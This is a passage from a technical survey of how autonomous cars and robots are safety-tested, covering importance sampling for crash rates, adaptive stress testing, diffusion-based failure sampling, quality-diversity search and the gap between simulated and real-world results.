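In the example, cutting in is the only dangerous manoeuvre the selected car can make, so V/C is 1 for a cut-in and 0 for everything else. With ε at 0.5, the probability of a cut-in rises from 0.001 to 0.5005. A cut-in then has a weight of about 0.002, as in the earlier calculation, and any other manoeuvre has a weight of 2.

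The figure of 3,000 makes more sense in the 2025 version, which multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000 and caps the result at 0.1 for intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. A collision probability of 1 in 100,000 would rise to 0.03 at an intersection, but only to 0.01 on a main road. The Autoware.Universe experiment probably used this capped multiplier rather than the mixture.

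Finally, the program weights each crash by the product of the factors P/q for all the changed decisions in that run, then averages over all the runs.

### A thousand times the human rate

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track, each ending when the vehicle completed the route or crashed. The laps took about 936 hours on several cloud servers. They gave the crash rate cited earlier, 0.00301 crashes per mile, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

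The simulation counted even impacts below 5 mph, but the human figure comes from public crash records, which probably omit many minor bumps. If only 22% of the simulated crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the insurance institute's sample, Autoware.Universe would still crash more than 200 times as often as a human driver.

Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a system this unsafe. At 3 crashes per thousand miles, plain random sampling would give a 10% error after about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling reduces the required mileage much more when the car is nearly as safe as a human driver, as in the experiments of Feng and colleagues.

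The laps also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. At one roundabout, Autoware.Universe replanned its route to avoid a car edging in, then stopped and could not continue. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Elsewhere, the software braked in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because the part that predicts other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic lights.

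The first of these faults does not necessarily affect the crash rate. According to the 2025 version, the researchers excluded runs in which the car got stuck, so a car stopped in a roundabout did not count as a failure, even though it endangers others. The test also bypassed the cameras and other sensors, giving the software the exact positions of the other vehicles. The estimate therefore covers Autoware.Universe's decisions but not its perception, and crashes caused by failing to detect something would be additional.

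### The competency test

Liu and colleagues used a separate test to check whether a car has basic driving skills. It covers 14 competencies with 783 cases, including the 36 cut-ins described earlier. They ran every case three times, and a car failed a competency if it collided even once.

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
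| Following the car ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Car alongside drifts into the lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Another car turns left across the path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Another car turns right into the path | 72 | 3% | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
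| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Traffic light changes | 40 | 0% | Pass |

Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. It also passed 6 in the 2025 version, but not the same 6. In that version, it failed on cut-ins, with collisions in 14 of 46 cases, and passed on left turns and joining a roundabout. The researchers later changed the number of cases for cut-ins and left turns but not for joining a roundabout, so the choice of cases may not explain all the differences.

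As with the cut-ins, the researchers chose most of these cases to cover low, medium and high risk rather than to match ordinary traffic, so the collision percentages do not estimate real-world crash rates.

What the researchers want from this test is confidence that a car which passes every case would also pass the cases in between. For this they rely on a *neighbourhood assumption*, a looser form of the uniformity hypothesis: if the car passes one case, it will very probably pass similar ones. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the risk δ(c) of case c:

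γ(c) = 1/δ(c)

Here γ(c) is the radius, so a pass in an easy case covers a wide area and a pass in a hard case covers a small one. The test therefore needs more cases where the risk is high. After n passes, the confidence is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫<sub>C</sub> p(A | c, c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>n</sub>) q(c) dc

C is the area that the neighbourhoods cover, p(A | c, c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>n</sub>) is the probability of a crash in case c given that the car passed all the tested cases, and q(c) is a sampling density proportional to the radius. Testers are meant to add cases until the confidence exceeds a target, which is 95% in Part II.

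Nobody has measured the probability of a hidden crash. For cut-ins, the researchers assume that there are no hidden crashes near a case the car passed. This makes the integral zero and the confidence 100% over the covered area, however the car behaves between the tested cases. The 95% is presumably the share of the space that the neighbourhoods cover, which would make it a coverage percentage with bins of different sizes.

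Without the neighbourhood assumption, the cut-in result is much weaker. If the 36 cases had been a random sample, 36 passes would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in less than about 8% of such cases. Repeating each case three times adds little, because the repeats are nearly identical. The researchers also tested a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software in ten cases on the real track, and it passed them all. By the same calculation, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

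The results for Autoware.Universe give some reason to doubt the assumption. In all six runs of two low-risk roundabout cases, it reached the merging point ahead of the other car but then braked, and the other car hit it from behind. The cases counted as low-risk because slight braking or acceleration would have avoided a collision, so a pass in a nearby case could have covered them.

Autoware.Universe also passed the test with a stopped car partly blocking the lane, but in one case it cleared the car by only 24 centimetres. If the car had stood slightly further into the lane, the two might have touched. Apollo crashed at a distance between two that were safe, which shows more clearly how the assumption can fail.

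Still, the two tests are useful for different decisions. If a car hits most pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, its developers need to fix that, whatever its overall crash rate. A car that passes all 14 competencies could still crash too often in ordinary traffic, for example because it repeatedly gets into situations that leave it little room to react. The crash-rate test includes such crashes because the car's own driving affects which dangers it meets.

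### What breaks the estimate

Importance sampling corrects for testing scenarios at different frequencies than the traffic model predicts, but not for errors in the model itself. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, the estimate for crashes after cut-ins will be half what it should be. More runs will reduce the random error in that estimate without correcting the bias.

Feng and colleagues assume, for example, that the surrounding vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently at each step. Two drivers who swerve at once to avoid the same object would break this assumption, and the model could make such an event far too rare. The model can have errors of this kind and still produce a realistic overall crash rate, because too many crashes of one type can offset too few of another. Testers need to check the model against real traffic separately.

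Even with a perfect traffic model, a few very large weights can ruin the estimate. In the cut-in example, a run without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, which is 1,000 times the weight of a run with one. This didn't matter while runs without a cut-in never ended in a crash. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 of those runs, perhaps because it sometimes misjudges a bend. The true crash probability then rises from 1 to 11 in 100,000.

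Of the 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have no cut-in, so the tester can expect one crash among them, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none. If none occurs, the tester will report a rate of 1 in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 10%, when the true rate is 11 times as high. If one does occur, it will contribute ten times as much to the estimate as all 100 cut-in crashes together. The calculated error will also jump, so the tester will at least know to make more runs.

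The natural part of the mixture limits this problem. Since q is never less than ε times P, no single decision can have a weight above 1/ε, or 2 when ε is 0.5. Without the natural part, a manoeuvre that the program wrongly rated as almost harmless could have a weight of thousands. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so the weights of ten changed decisions could still multiply to 1,024.

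The number of runs needed is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues repeated their experiment ten times for each value of ε. For the driving program that had first needed 23,200 runs, the averages ranged from about 2,300 to 9,400. Part of this spread may come from the stopping rule, which ends testing when the estimated error is small enough. That estimate is too low if a rare, heavily weighted crash has not yet occurred.

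If q is zero for some kind of crash that happens in traffic, the estimate leaves it out, and nothing in the results shows that it is missing. Keeping some natural driving in the mixture prevents this for everything in the traffic model. But if the model of a human driver wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre is harmless, that prediction gives no basis for sampling it more often, and the tester may wait as long to see the crash as with plain sampling. A search method such as adaptive stress testing might find the crash sooner, but would not by itself show how often it happens.

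Simulation never produces events outside the traffic model, whatever mixture it samples from. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after two incidents. In one, three cars drove into an active construction zone. In the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's motor vehicle department said that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and machinery.

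A simulator with only ordinary traffic and inattentive drivers would not produce either situation. Even if the engineers added a construction zone, a test that counts only crashes would record a drive through it as a success unless the car hit something.

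## Using test results to choose the next tests

Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs. In dynamic test refinement, a program scores possible scenarios based on the results so far, runs the best-scoring ones, and then updates the scores. The kinds of scenarios it finds depend on the scoring criteria.

### Three aims and their scores

Engineers may want the next test to fill a gap in coverage, to find any failure at all, or to find the likeliest failure. In the earlier cut-in example, the car had 1 metre to spare when the gap was 12 metres and 4 metres to spare when it was 15. Suppose gaps range from 5 to 40 metres and the car also passed a test at 40 metres with plenty of room.

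To fill a gap in coverage, they can score each untested scenario x by its distance from the nearest test x<sub>i</sub>:

score(x) = min<sub>i</sub> |x − x<sub>i</sub>|

The highest score goes to 27.5 metres, which is 12.5 metres from the nearest test on either side. The score doesn't depend on how the car performed in the earlier tests. If the items are separate events, as in the robot handover study, the program picks one that no test has covered yet, and a model checker can find a way to reach it.

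Engineers call the search for any failure *falsification*. The score is now a cost c(x) that falls as a run gets closer to failure, such as the smallest distance between the two cars. Shorter cut-in gaps tend to lower this cost, so the search moves from gaps of 12 metres towards 5. It may end with a cut-in after which no driver could have avoided a crash.

To find the likeliest failure, the score must also include p(x), the probability of the scenario in traffic. Corso and colleagues give this version:

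c′(x) = c(x) if the run is safe

c′(x) = −p(x) if the run fails

Until a run fails, the search works the same way as falsification. After that, it compares failures by how likely they are. If short gaps are rarer than long ones, the search moves back up from 5 metres to the longest gap at which the car still crashes, probably about 11 metres.

This score changes abruptly between safe runs and failures. The alternative c(x) − λp(x), where the engineers choose λ, may be easier for a search algorithm to handle. If λ is too small, likelihood hardly affects the score. If it is too large, an ordinary cut-in that the car handles safely gets the best score.

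### A cheap stand-in for the simulator

A detailed simulation can take minutes, so it helps to predict which runs are worth making. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues make these predictions with a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that GUARD uses. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. They varied the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles, and the angle of descent, from 1 to 7 degrees. In their model of normal approaches, most angles are close to 3 degrees. A run failed if the network did not detect the runway.

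For every point x, the Gaussian process gives a predicted failure probability f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x). In each round t, the program uses them to choose three tests:

- To explore, it picks the point with the highest σ̂(x) p(x)<sup>1/(αt)</sup>.
- To refine the boundary between success and failure, it picks the point with the highest [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 σ̂(x)] p(x)<sup>1/(αt)</sup>.
- To sample failures, it calculates h(x) = f̂(x) + 0.1 σ̂(x) and draws a point at random from the region where h(x) is at least 0.5, with probability proportional to h(x) p(x).

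The product f̂(1 − f̂) is 0.25 when the predicted failure probability is 0.5, but only 0.09 when it is 0.9, so the boundary rule favours points where the predicted outcome is most uncertain. The exponent 1/(αt), where α is a constant, reduces the influence of likelihood with each round. If α is 1, an approach that is 100 times as common as another gets 100 times the weight in the first round but only 1.6 times in the tenth. Early tests therefore concentrate on common approaches, and later tests include more of the rarer ones.

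The program runs the three tests in the simulator, refits the Gaussian process and starts the next round. After the last round, it divides the space into a grid of 500 × 500 points and calculates the share of the total probability at points where the model predicts failure. This estimates the failure probability without any more simulation.

After 333 rounds, the runway detector had failed in 571 of 999 runs. Its estimated failure probability was 0.0058, so plain random sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs. Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the true values.

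The researchers also tried the rules separately on an artificial problem with two failure regions, using 90 runs each time.

| Rule | Runs that failed | Coverage of the space | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 23% | 4.4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 6% | 93.7% |
| Sample failures | 71% | 7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 30% | 14% | 3.6% |

Without exploration, the boundary rule can use all its runs on the edge of one failure region and miss the other. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as the three rules together. But it found few failures, and the most likely of these was about an eighth as likely as the most likely failure the combined rules found.

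The method suits problems with few variables. With six variables, a grid with 500 points per variable would have more than 10<sup>16</sup> points. The time to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so fitting it to ten times as many tests takes about a thousand times as long.

### Adaptive stress testing

In many scenarios, the outcome depends on a sequence of events. If a tester can change two sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, one scenario has 400 variables. Adaptive stress testing builds such a sequence step by step. Lee (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to look for likely near-collisions in simulations of a prototype system that keeps aircraft apart.

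The method adds a second program, the adversary, which chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a sensor error or a move by a pedestrian. Like the Q-learning program in the robot tests, it learns by reinforcement, changing its choices to earn more reward. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used these rewards:

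- log p(a) at each step before the end, where a is the disturbance
- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −M − k d<sub>min</sub> if the run ends without one, where d<sub>min</sub> is the smallest distance between the vehicles

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among all the runs that end in a collision, the most likely sequence receives the highest total reward. If a run ends without a collision, the last reward is a penalty equal to M plus k times the closest distance between the vehicles in metres. The researchers set M to 5,000 and k to 1,000, so the penalty was 7,000 when the vehicles came no closer than 2 metres. The distance term gives the adversary feedback to learn from before it has caused any collisions.

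The size of the penalty, M, affects what kind of failure the adversary finds. In trials with M at 500, 45% of runs ended in a collision, and the average log-probability was −2,465. With M at 10,000, 96% of runs ended in a collision, but the average log-probability fell to −5,360. The larger penalty produced more collisions through much less likely disturbances, although results for values of M in between did not follow a steady trend.

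*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that a neural-network adversary discovers more probable failures, with less effort, than a search through a tree of possible moves. According to an overview by Stanford AI Lab, the tree search can work even if the tester controls only the simulator's random seed. A company could therefore have its software tested without revealing how the software works.

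Lee also describes a version that compares two systems and looks for scenarios in which only one of them fails. Engineers can use it after a software update to search for failures that the old software did not have.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

An adversary that gets the highest reward from one likely failure may keep producing that failure instead of finding others. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) describes a method intended to generate the whole range of failures in the proportions in which they would occur. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to examples step by step until they are unrecognisable, and the model learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into new examples.

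Here the examples are sequences of disturbances. Each has a robustness r, which measures how far the run stayed from failure. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Draw sequences from the realistic distribution p(x), run them, record r for each and train the model on them.
2. Set a threshold r<sub>next</sub> = max(r<sub>fail</sub>, Q), where r<sub>fail</sub> is the level that counts as failure and Q is the value that separates the worst runs, typically the worst half, from the rest.
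3. Ask the model for sequences with a robustness between r<sub>fail</sub> and the threshold, and run them.
4. Calculate a new threshold, retrain the model on the worst sequences collected so far, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches r<sub>fail</sub>.

Suppose that robustness is the closest distance between two vehicles, and that ten runs have distances of 1, 2, 3, up to 10 metres. If the program keeps the worst 30%, the threshold is 3 metres, and the program targets distances between 0 and 3 metres in the next batch. This rule doesn't directly favour likely disturbances, but likelihood still affects the search through the first batch, when the model learns what ordinary disturbances look like.

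The researchers tested the method on a simulated moon lander. They first collected 1,000 failures by plain sampling to use as a reference set, which took 2 billion runs, or the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Then they gave each search method 100,000 runs. After training, 91% of the samples from adaptive stress testing failed, compared with 67% from the diffusion model. But the samples from adaptive stress testing came close to only 3% of the reference failures, while the diffusion samples came close to 88%.

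*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar advantage over the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the worst runs. In one driving scenario, the cross-entropy method generated too many failures of a rare kind and too few of the more common ones. The diffusion model matched the true distribution better, although at most 21% of its samples ended in a collision.

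### A commercial truck planner

Most earlier experiments with these methods used simple driving programs. Warner and colleagues, some of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling to a commercial truck planner, the software that chooses the truck's path and speed.

In their main scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway while sensor errors make the car appear in the wrong place. The standard deviation of the error along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. The researchers chose this figure to represent the largest error an acceptable sensor could have, and did not measure it on a real sensor.

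| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is a crash rate. The adversary had trained for 1,000 runs to cause collisions, so its percentage measures how well it had learned to do that. The diffusion model also generated sensor errors to cause collisions. Converting either figure to a crash rate would require likelihood weights, as in importance sampling, and the study does not calculate any.

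Only the plain runs are a fair sample of the assumed errors. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the 3/n rule gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate per cut-in of this kind, with this amount of sensor error. The bound does not apply to collisions per mile.

The diffusion model's low percentage may be partly due to its short training. Its training used two batches of 500 runs, whereas Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 runs for each problem. However, its collisions involved much more likely errors, by a factor of about 10<sup>599</sup> if the difference in average log-probability is taken literally. This comparison is rough because log-probability is summed over the steps of a run, and runs that end sooner have fewer steps.

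Warner and colleagues also describe the diffusion failures as more diverse, which agrees with the moon lander results. However, they report no measure of diversity for the truck, and the diffusion sample contained only nine collisions.

They judged four of the nine unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², which is beyond its capability. They attributed the other five to the planner. For a truck approaching a slower car, the required braking is

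v² / (2d)

where v is the difference in speed and d is the distance between them. At a difference of 10 m/s, the truck needs to brake at 5 m/s² when the car is 10 metres away. Half a second later, if the truck has not braked, the car is 5 metres away and the truck needs 10 m/s².

A collision can therefore become unavoidable very late. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The planner might have prevented some of the four collisions by reacting earlier.

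To help engineers find the causes of 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing, the researchers sorted the sensor errors into three typical patterns. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. An engineer can then look for a fault in the truck's perception that would produce such a pattern.

### Searching for difficulty and variety

Designers of a robot that works with people may want to know the range of conditions in which it fails. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) studies a robot arm that helps a person pick up one of two bottles. The person steers with a joystick, and the robot works out which bottle they want and moves towards it.

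The researchers wanted scenarios that varied in the distance between the bottles and in how far the person's steering strayed from a straight path. They divided the first measure into 25 intervals and the second into 100, which gives 2,500 cells. They measured a scenario's difficulty by the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

The study used a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the hardest scenario found so far in each cell. It begins with 100 random scenarios, then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly and runs the result. It keeps the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the robot took longer than in the scenario already there. A slightly changed scenario often falls into a neighbouring cell, so the search spreads outwards from the scenarios it has already found.

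The researchers compared it with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimisation method that searches only for the hardest scenario. Each method had 10,000 runs. The last column shows the total time stored in the cells divided by the number of cells filled.

| Method | Cells filled | Average time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48% | 6.4 seconds |
| CMA-ES | 39% | 7.6 seconds |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 7.1 seconds |

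CMA-ES found slightly harder scenarios than MAP-Elites but filled far fewer cells. Random sampling filled fewer cells than MAP-Elites because bottles placed at random are usually a medium distance apart, and five random steering errors rarely add up to a very small or very large total.

Some failures were predictable, such as the robot choosing the wrong bottle when the person steered badly. But the robot also failed when the person steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood directly behind the other. As the arm passed close to the near bottle on its way to the far one, the robot calculated that the near bottle was almost certainly the target and stopped there. The researchers traced this to a formula that sharply lowered the cost of any bottle near the arm. When they removed that part of the formula, the robot reached the right bottle.

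The failure also depended on the simulated person, who steered more gently as the arm approached each point on the planned path. A real person could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way. The researchers had chosen two features to vary, and the alignment of the bottles was not one of them. They suggest adding it and searching again, so test results can change the list of situations as well as the next scenario.

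Running 10,000 simulations is slow when each takes minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict a simulation's outcome. Their program searches the network's predictions for hard and varied scenarios and runs the most promising ones in the simulator. It then retrains the network on the results, which helps correct any wrong predictions the search exploited.

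The researchers scored each method by adding up the difficulty of the scenarios in all the cells. On the joystick task, their best version scored 21,400 after 10,000 runs, compared with 11,758 for MAP-Elites and 9,647 for random sampling. But these runs last only seconds, so the extra computing took more time than it saved. The extra computing did save time on a longer task, in which a person labels boxes while the robot stamps them. On that task, the advantage over MAP-Elites depended on which features the researchers varied, and for one pair it was not statistically significant.

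Guided search has little advantage over random sampling when failures are common. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) used random sampling, genetic algorithms and quality-diversity search to test a factory robot working near a person. They monitored five dangerous events, such as a collision or the arm moving too fast. Every method triggered all five within 1,000 runs and covered 54% to 55% of the pairs of conditions. The events were so common that only one of the six batches contained a run with none of them. Full coverage was impossible because some pairs could not occur, such as the person standing at the workbench and the welder at once.

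### Many versions of one failure

A search that has found one failure can score well by repeating it with small changes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that adaptive stress testing tends to do this. It adds a reward for runs that differ from earlier ones, which produced more varied failures. But the researchers have to define "different", and a crude measure would reward irrelevant changes. DoppelTest's duplicate accidents, for example, differed in objects that had no effect on how the car should drive.

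Another remedy is to accept a safer scenario now and then, so that the search can leave an area it has already explored. In simulated annealing, the program moves from scenario x to a new scenario x′ with a higher cost with probability

exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x)))

If β is 1 and the new cost is higher by 2, the program accepts the new scenario about 14% of the time. Raising β makes such moves rarer. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* combined this rule with larger and smaller changes to the scenario and tested Apollo behind a braking car. The search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, including 97% of those that ended in a crash. The study could calculate these percentages because it had only four variables and 60,480 possible scenarios, few enough to check them all and count the dangerous ones.

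### Unlikely and unfair failures

Falsification and quality-diversity search ignore likelihood, so they can find failures that hardly ever happen. But when the score includes likelihood, an adversary may learn to choose only likely actions and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*.

Testers usually counter this with a second reward for getting close to failure, such as the distance term in the truck study, but they don't always have a good measure of closeness. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising states and returns to them to explore further. In a simulation of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, Go-Explore found failures without a distance reward, including in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none.

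Likelihood scores also have a weakness, because a sequence of errors can have an ordinary score and still be of a kind that almost never occurs. The truck study adds up log-probabilities step by step, and for the bell-shaped errors it assumes, the total depends on the size of each error but not its direction. A hundred errors of one standard deviation, all to the left, therefore score the same as a hundred of that size with left and right mixed. If the errors are independent, however, the chance that all hundred point the same way is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. A misaligned real sensor may produce errors that all point the same way, and a model with independent errors would greatly underestimate how often that happens.

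The adversary can also make odd choices that do nothing to cause the collision. To make the truck crash, the errors had to shift the car's apparent position to the left, but the adversary first shifted it to the right. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which they suggest changing.

Even a likely failure may not be the fault of the car under test. Corso and colleagues describe a search that penalises other drivers for breaking traffic laws. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation* instead rewards failures in which the car itself behaves improperly under formal driving rules. Both methods make the results more useful for improving the car, but they also steer the search away from illegal behaviour by other drivers, which the car will meet on real roads.

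### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have tested the wrong scenarios. The 3/n rule does not help, because it applies only to independent runs drawn from realistic traffic. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure one can be that the system is safe after such a search.

Testers can at least measure how well the search has covered the space. One formula that Corso and colleagues describe uses a grid of n points with spacing δ:

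C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(d<sub>j</sub>, δ)/δ

Here d<sub>j</sub> is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. If the grid consists of cut-in gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, and a search has run tests at 11, 12 and 13 metres, the distances are 1, 7, 17 and 27 metres. The formula caps the last two at 10, so coverage is 30%. Adding a test at 30 metres would raise coverage to 55%, while adding one at 11.5 metres would not change it.

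Corso and colleagues also describe a stopping rule for spaces that tests cannot fill completely, for example because some states are unreachable. Testing ends when each new test adds very little coverage. But a search that keeps returning to gaps of 11 to 13 metres would meet this condition even if it had never tried gaps of 30 or 40 metres. Engineers can guard against this by reserving some runs for exploration, as Bayesian safety validation does, though these runs cannot fill the space when there are many variables.

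Testers can also reserve some runs for plain random sampling, which supports a claim about the failure rate whether or not the search finds anything. Random sampling is slow, though: in the truck study, the 2,000 random runs took 26 hours, while the 300 evaluation runs of adaptive stress testing took about five and a half. Lowering the upper bound on the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.015% would take 20,000 random runs without a collision.

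## How far simulated results hold in the real world

Nearly all the failures, coverage percentages and crash rates so far come from simulators, which can be wrong. A simulator's sensors may detect a pedestrian a real camera would miss in low sun. Its physics may let the car brake harder or turn more sharply than a real car can. Its drivers and pedestrians may do things that real people would not, and its traffic model may make events such as cut-ins too common or too rare.

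How much a simulation error matters depends on what engineers want to conclude. If cut-ins are rarer than the model predicts, the estimated crash rate is wrong, but a collision after a cut-in at 11 metres is still a real failure. The coverage percentage doesn't change either, as long as every cell counts equally. Errors in simulated sensors, physics or human behaviour can affect the crash rate, the failures found and the coverage. Weak simulated brakes can cause a collision that the real car would avoid. Tests can fill the coverage cell for fog even though the simulated fog hardly affects the camera. All of these errors feed into the estimated crash rate, where some may cancel out.

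In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. They distinguish false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. They note that more realistic images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is near its braking limit. Only three of the studies measured sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes together. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* also judged simulators by their purpose, since one good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception.

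### The same tests on a track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this with a Lincoln running Apollo. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitating partway. The researchers varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests.

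They then chose seven of these tests and ran them 23 times on a Californian test track, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Narrowly safe | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulator's in 19 of the 23 runs. The simulator had predicted that five runs would be unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. The simulator was useful for choosing track tests, which matters because setting them up took eight people half a day.

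The results are much weaker evidence that a car that passes in simulation is safe. Of the 15 track runs that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 32%. Since 98% of the simulated tests were safe, if 1 in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, they would account for more than 80% of all unsafe runs. That is probably an overestimate, because 10 of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to failure.

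The distances varied more than the pass-or-fail results. In one test, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Part of the variation arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand.

Fremont and colleagues used the timings recorded in four track runs to simulate each run five more times. They then measured the largest deviation between paths, treating one metre as equal to one second. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units, but from each other by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope accurately. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

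### Separating sensor errors from physics errors

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small indoor vehicle to find which errors cause the differences between simulated and real results. Besides fully simulated and fully real tests, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real vehicle drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, a program inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

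One of the two driving systems tested is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended with the vehicle hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

| Course and system | Simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
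| Obstacles near a bend, camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles near a bend, depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation wrongly predicted that the camera system would fail near the bend and that it would work in the unfamiliar room. Simulation also failed to predict any of the depth-sensor system's failures. When the researchers gave that system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real vehicle completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception.

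The simulator's physics was also poor. Given the same steering commands, the simulated vehicle's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real vehicle's. This error probably mattered less because the depth-sensor system keeps comparing the vehicle's position with its planned path and correcting the steering. Such errors may matter more for a full-size car in an emergency, when the tyres are close to losing grip and steering corrections have less effect.

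### Simulators that disagree

Engineers without a test track can at least compare simulators. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

Most of this agreement was on safe runs. Only 1.7% of scenarios led to a failure in both simulators. Depending on the driving system and which simulator is the reference, only 6.5% to 25.4% of the failures found in one simulator also occurred in the other. An overall agreement rate can hide this problem. If two simulators each produce failures in a different 10% of scenarios, their results match in 80% of scenarios even though they have no failures in common.

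Disagreement between simulators can make a search for failures useless. In a cut-in scenario, searches of about 600 tests each in a simple simulator found no failure that also occurred in a detailed one. Searches of about 320 tests each in the detailed simulator found 129 failures on average.

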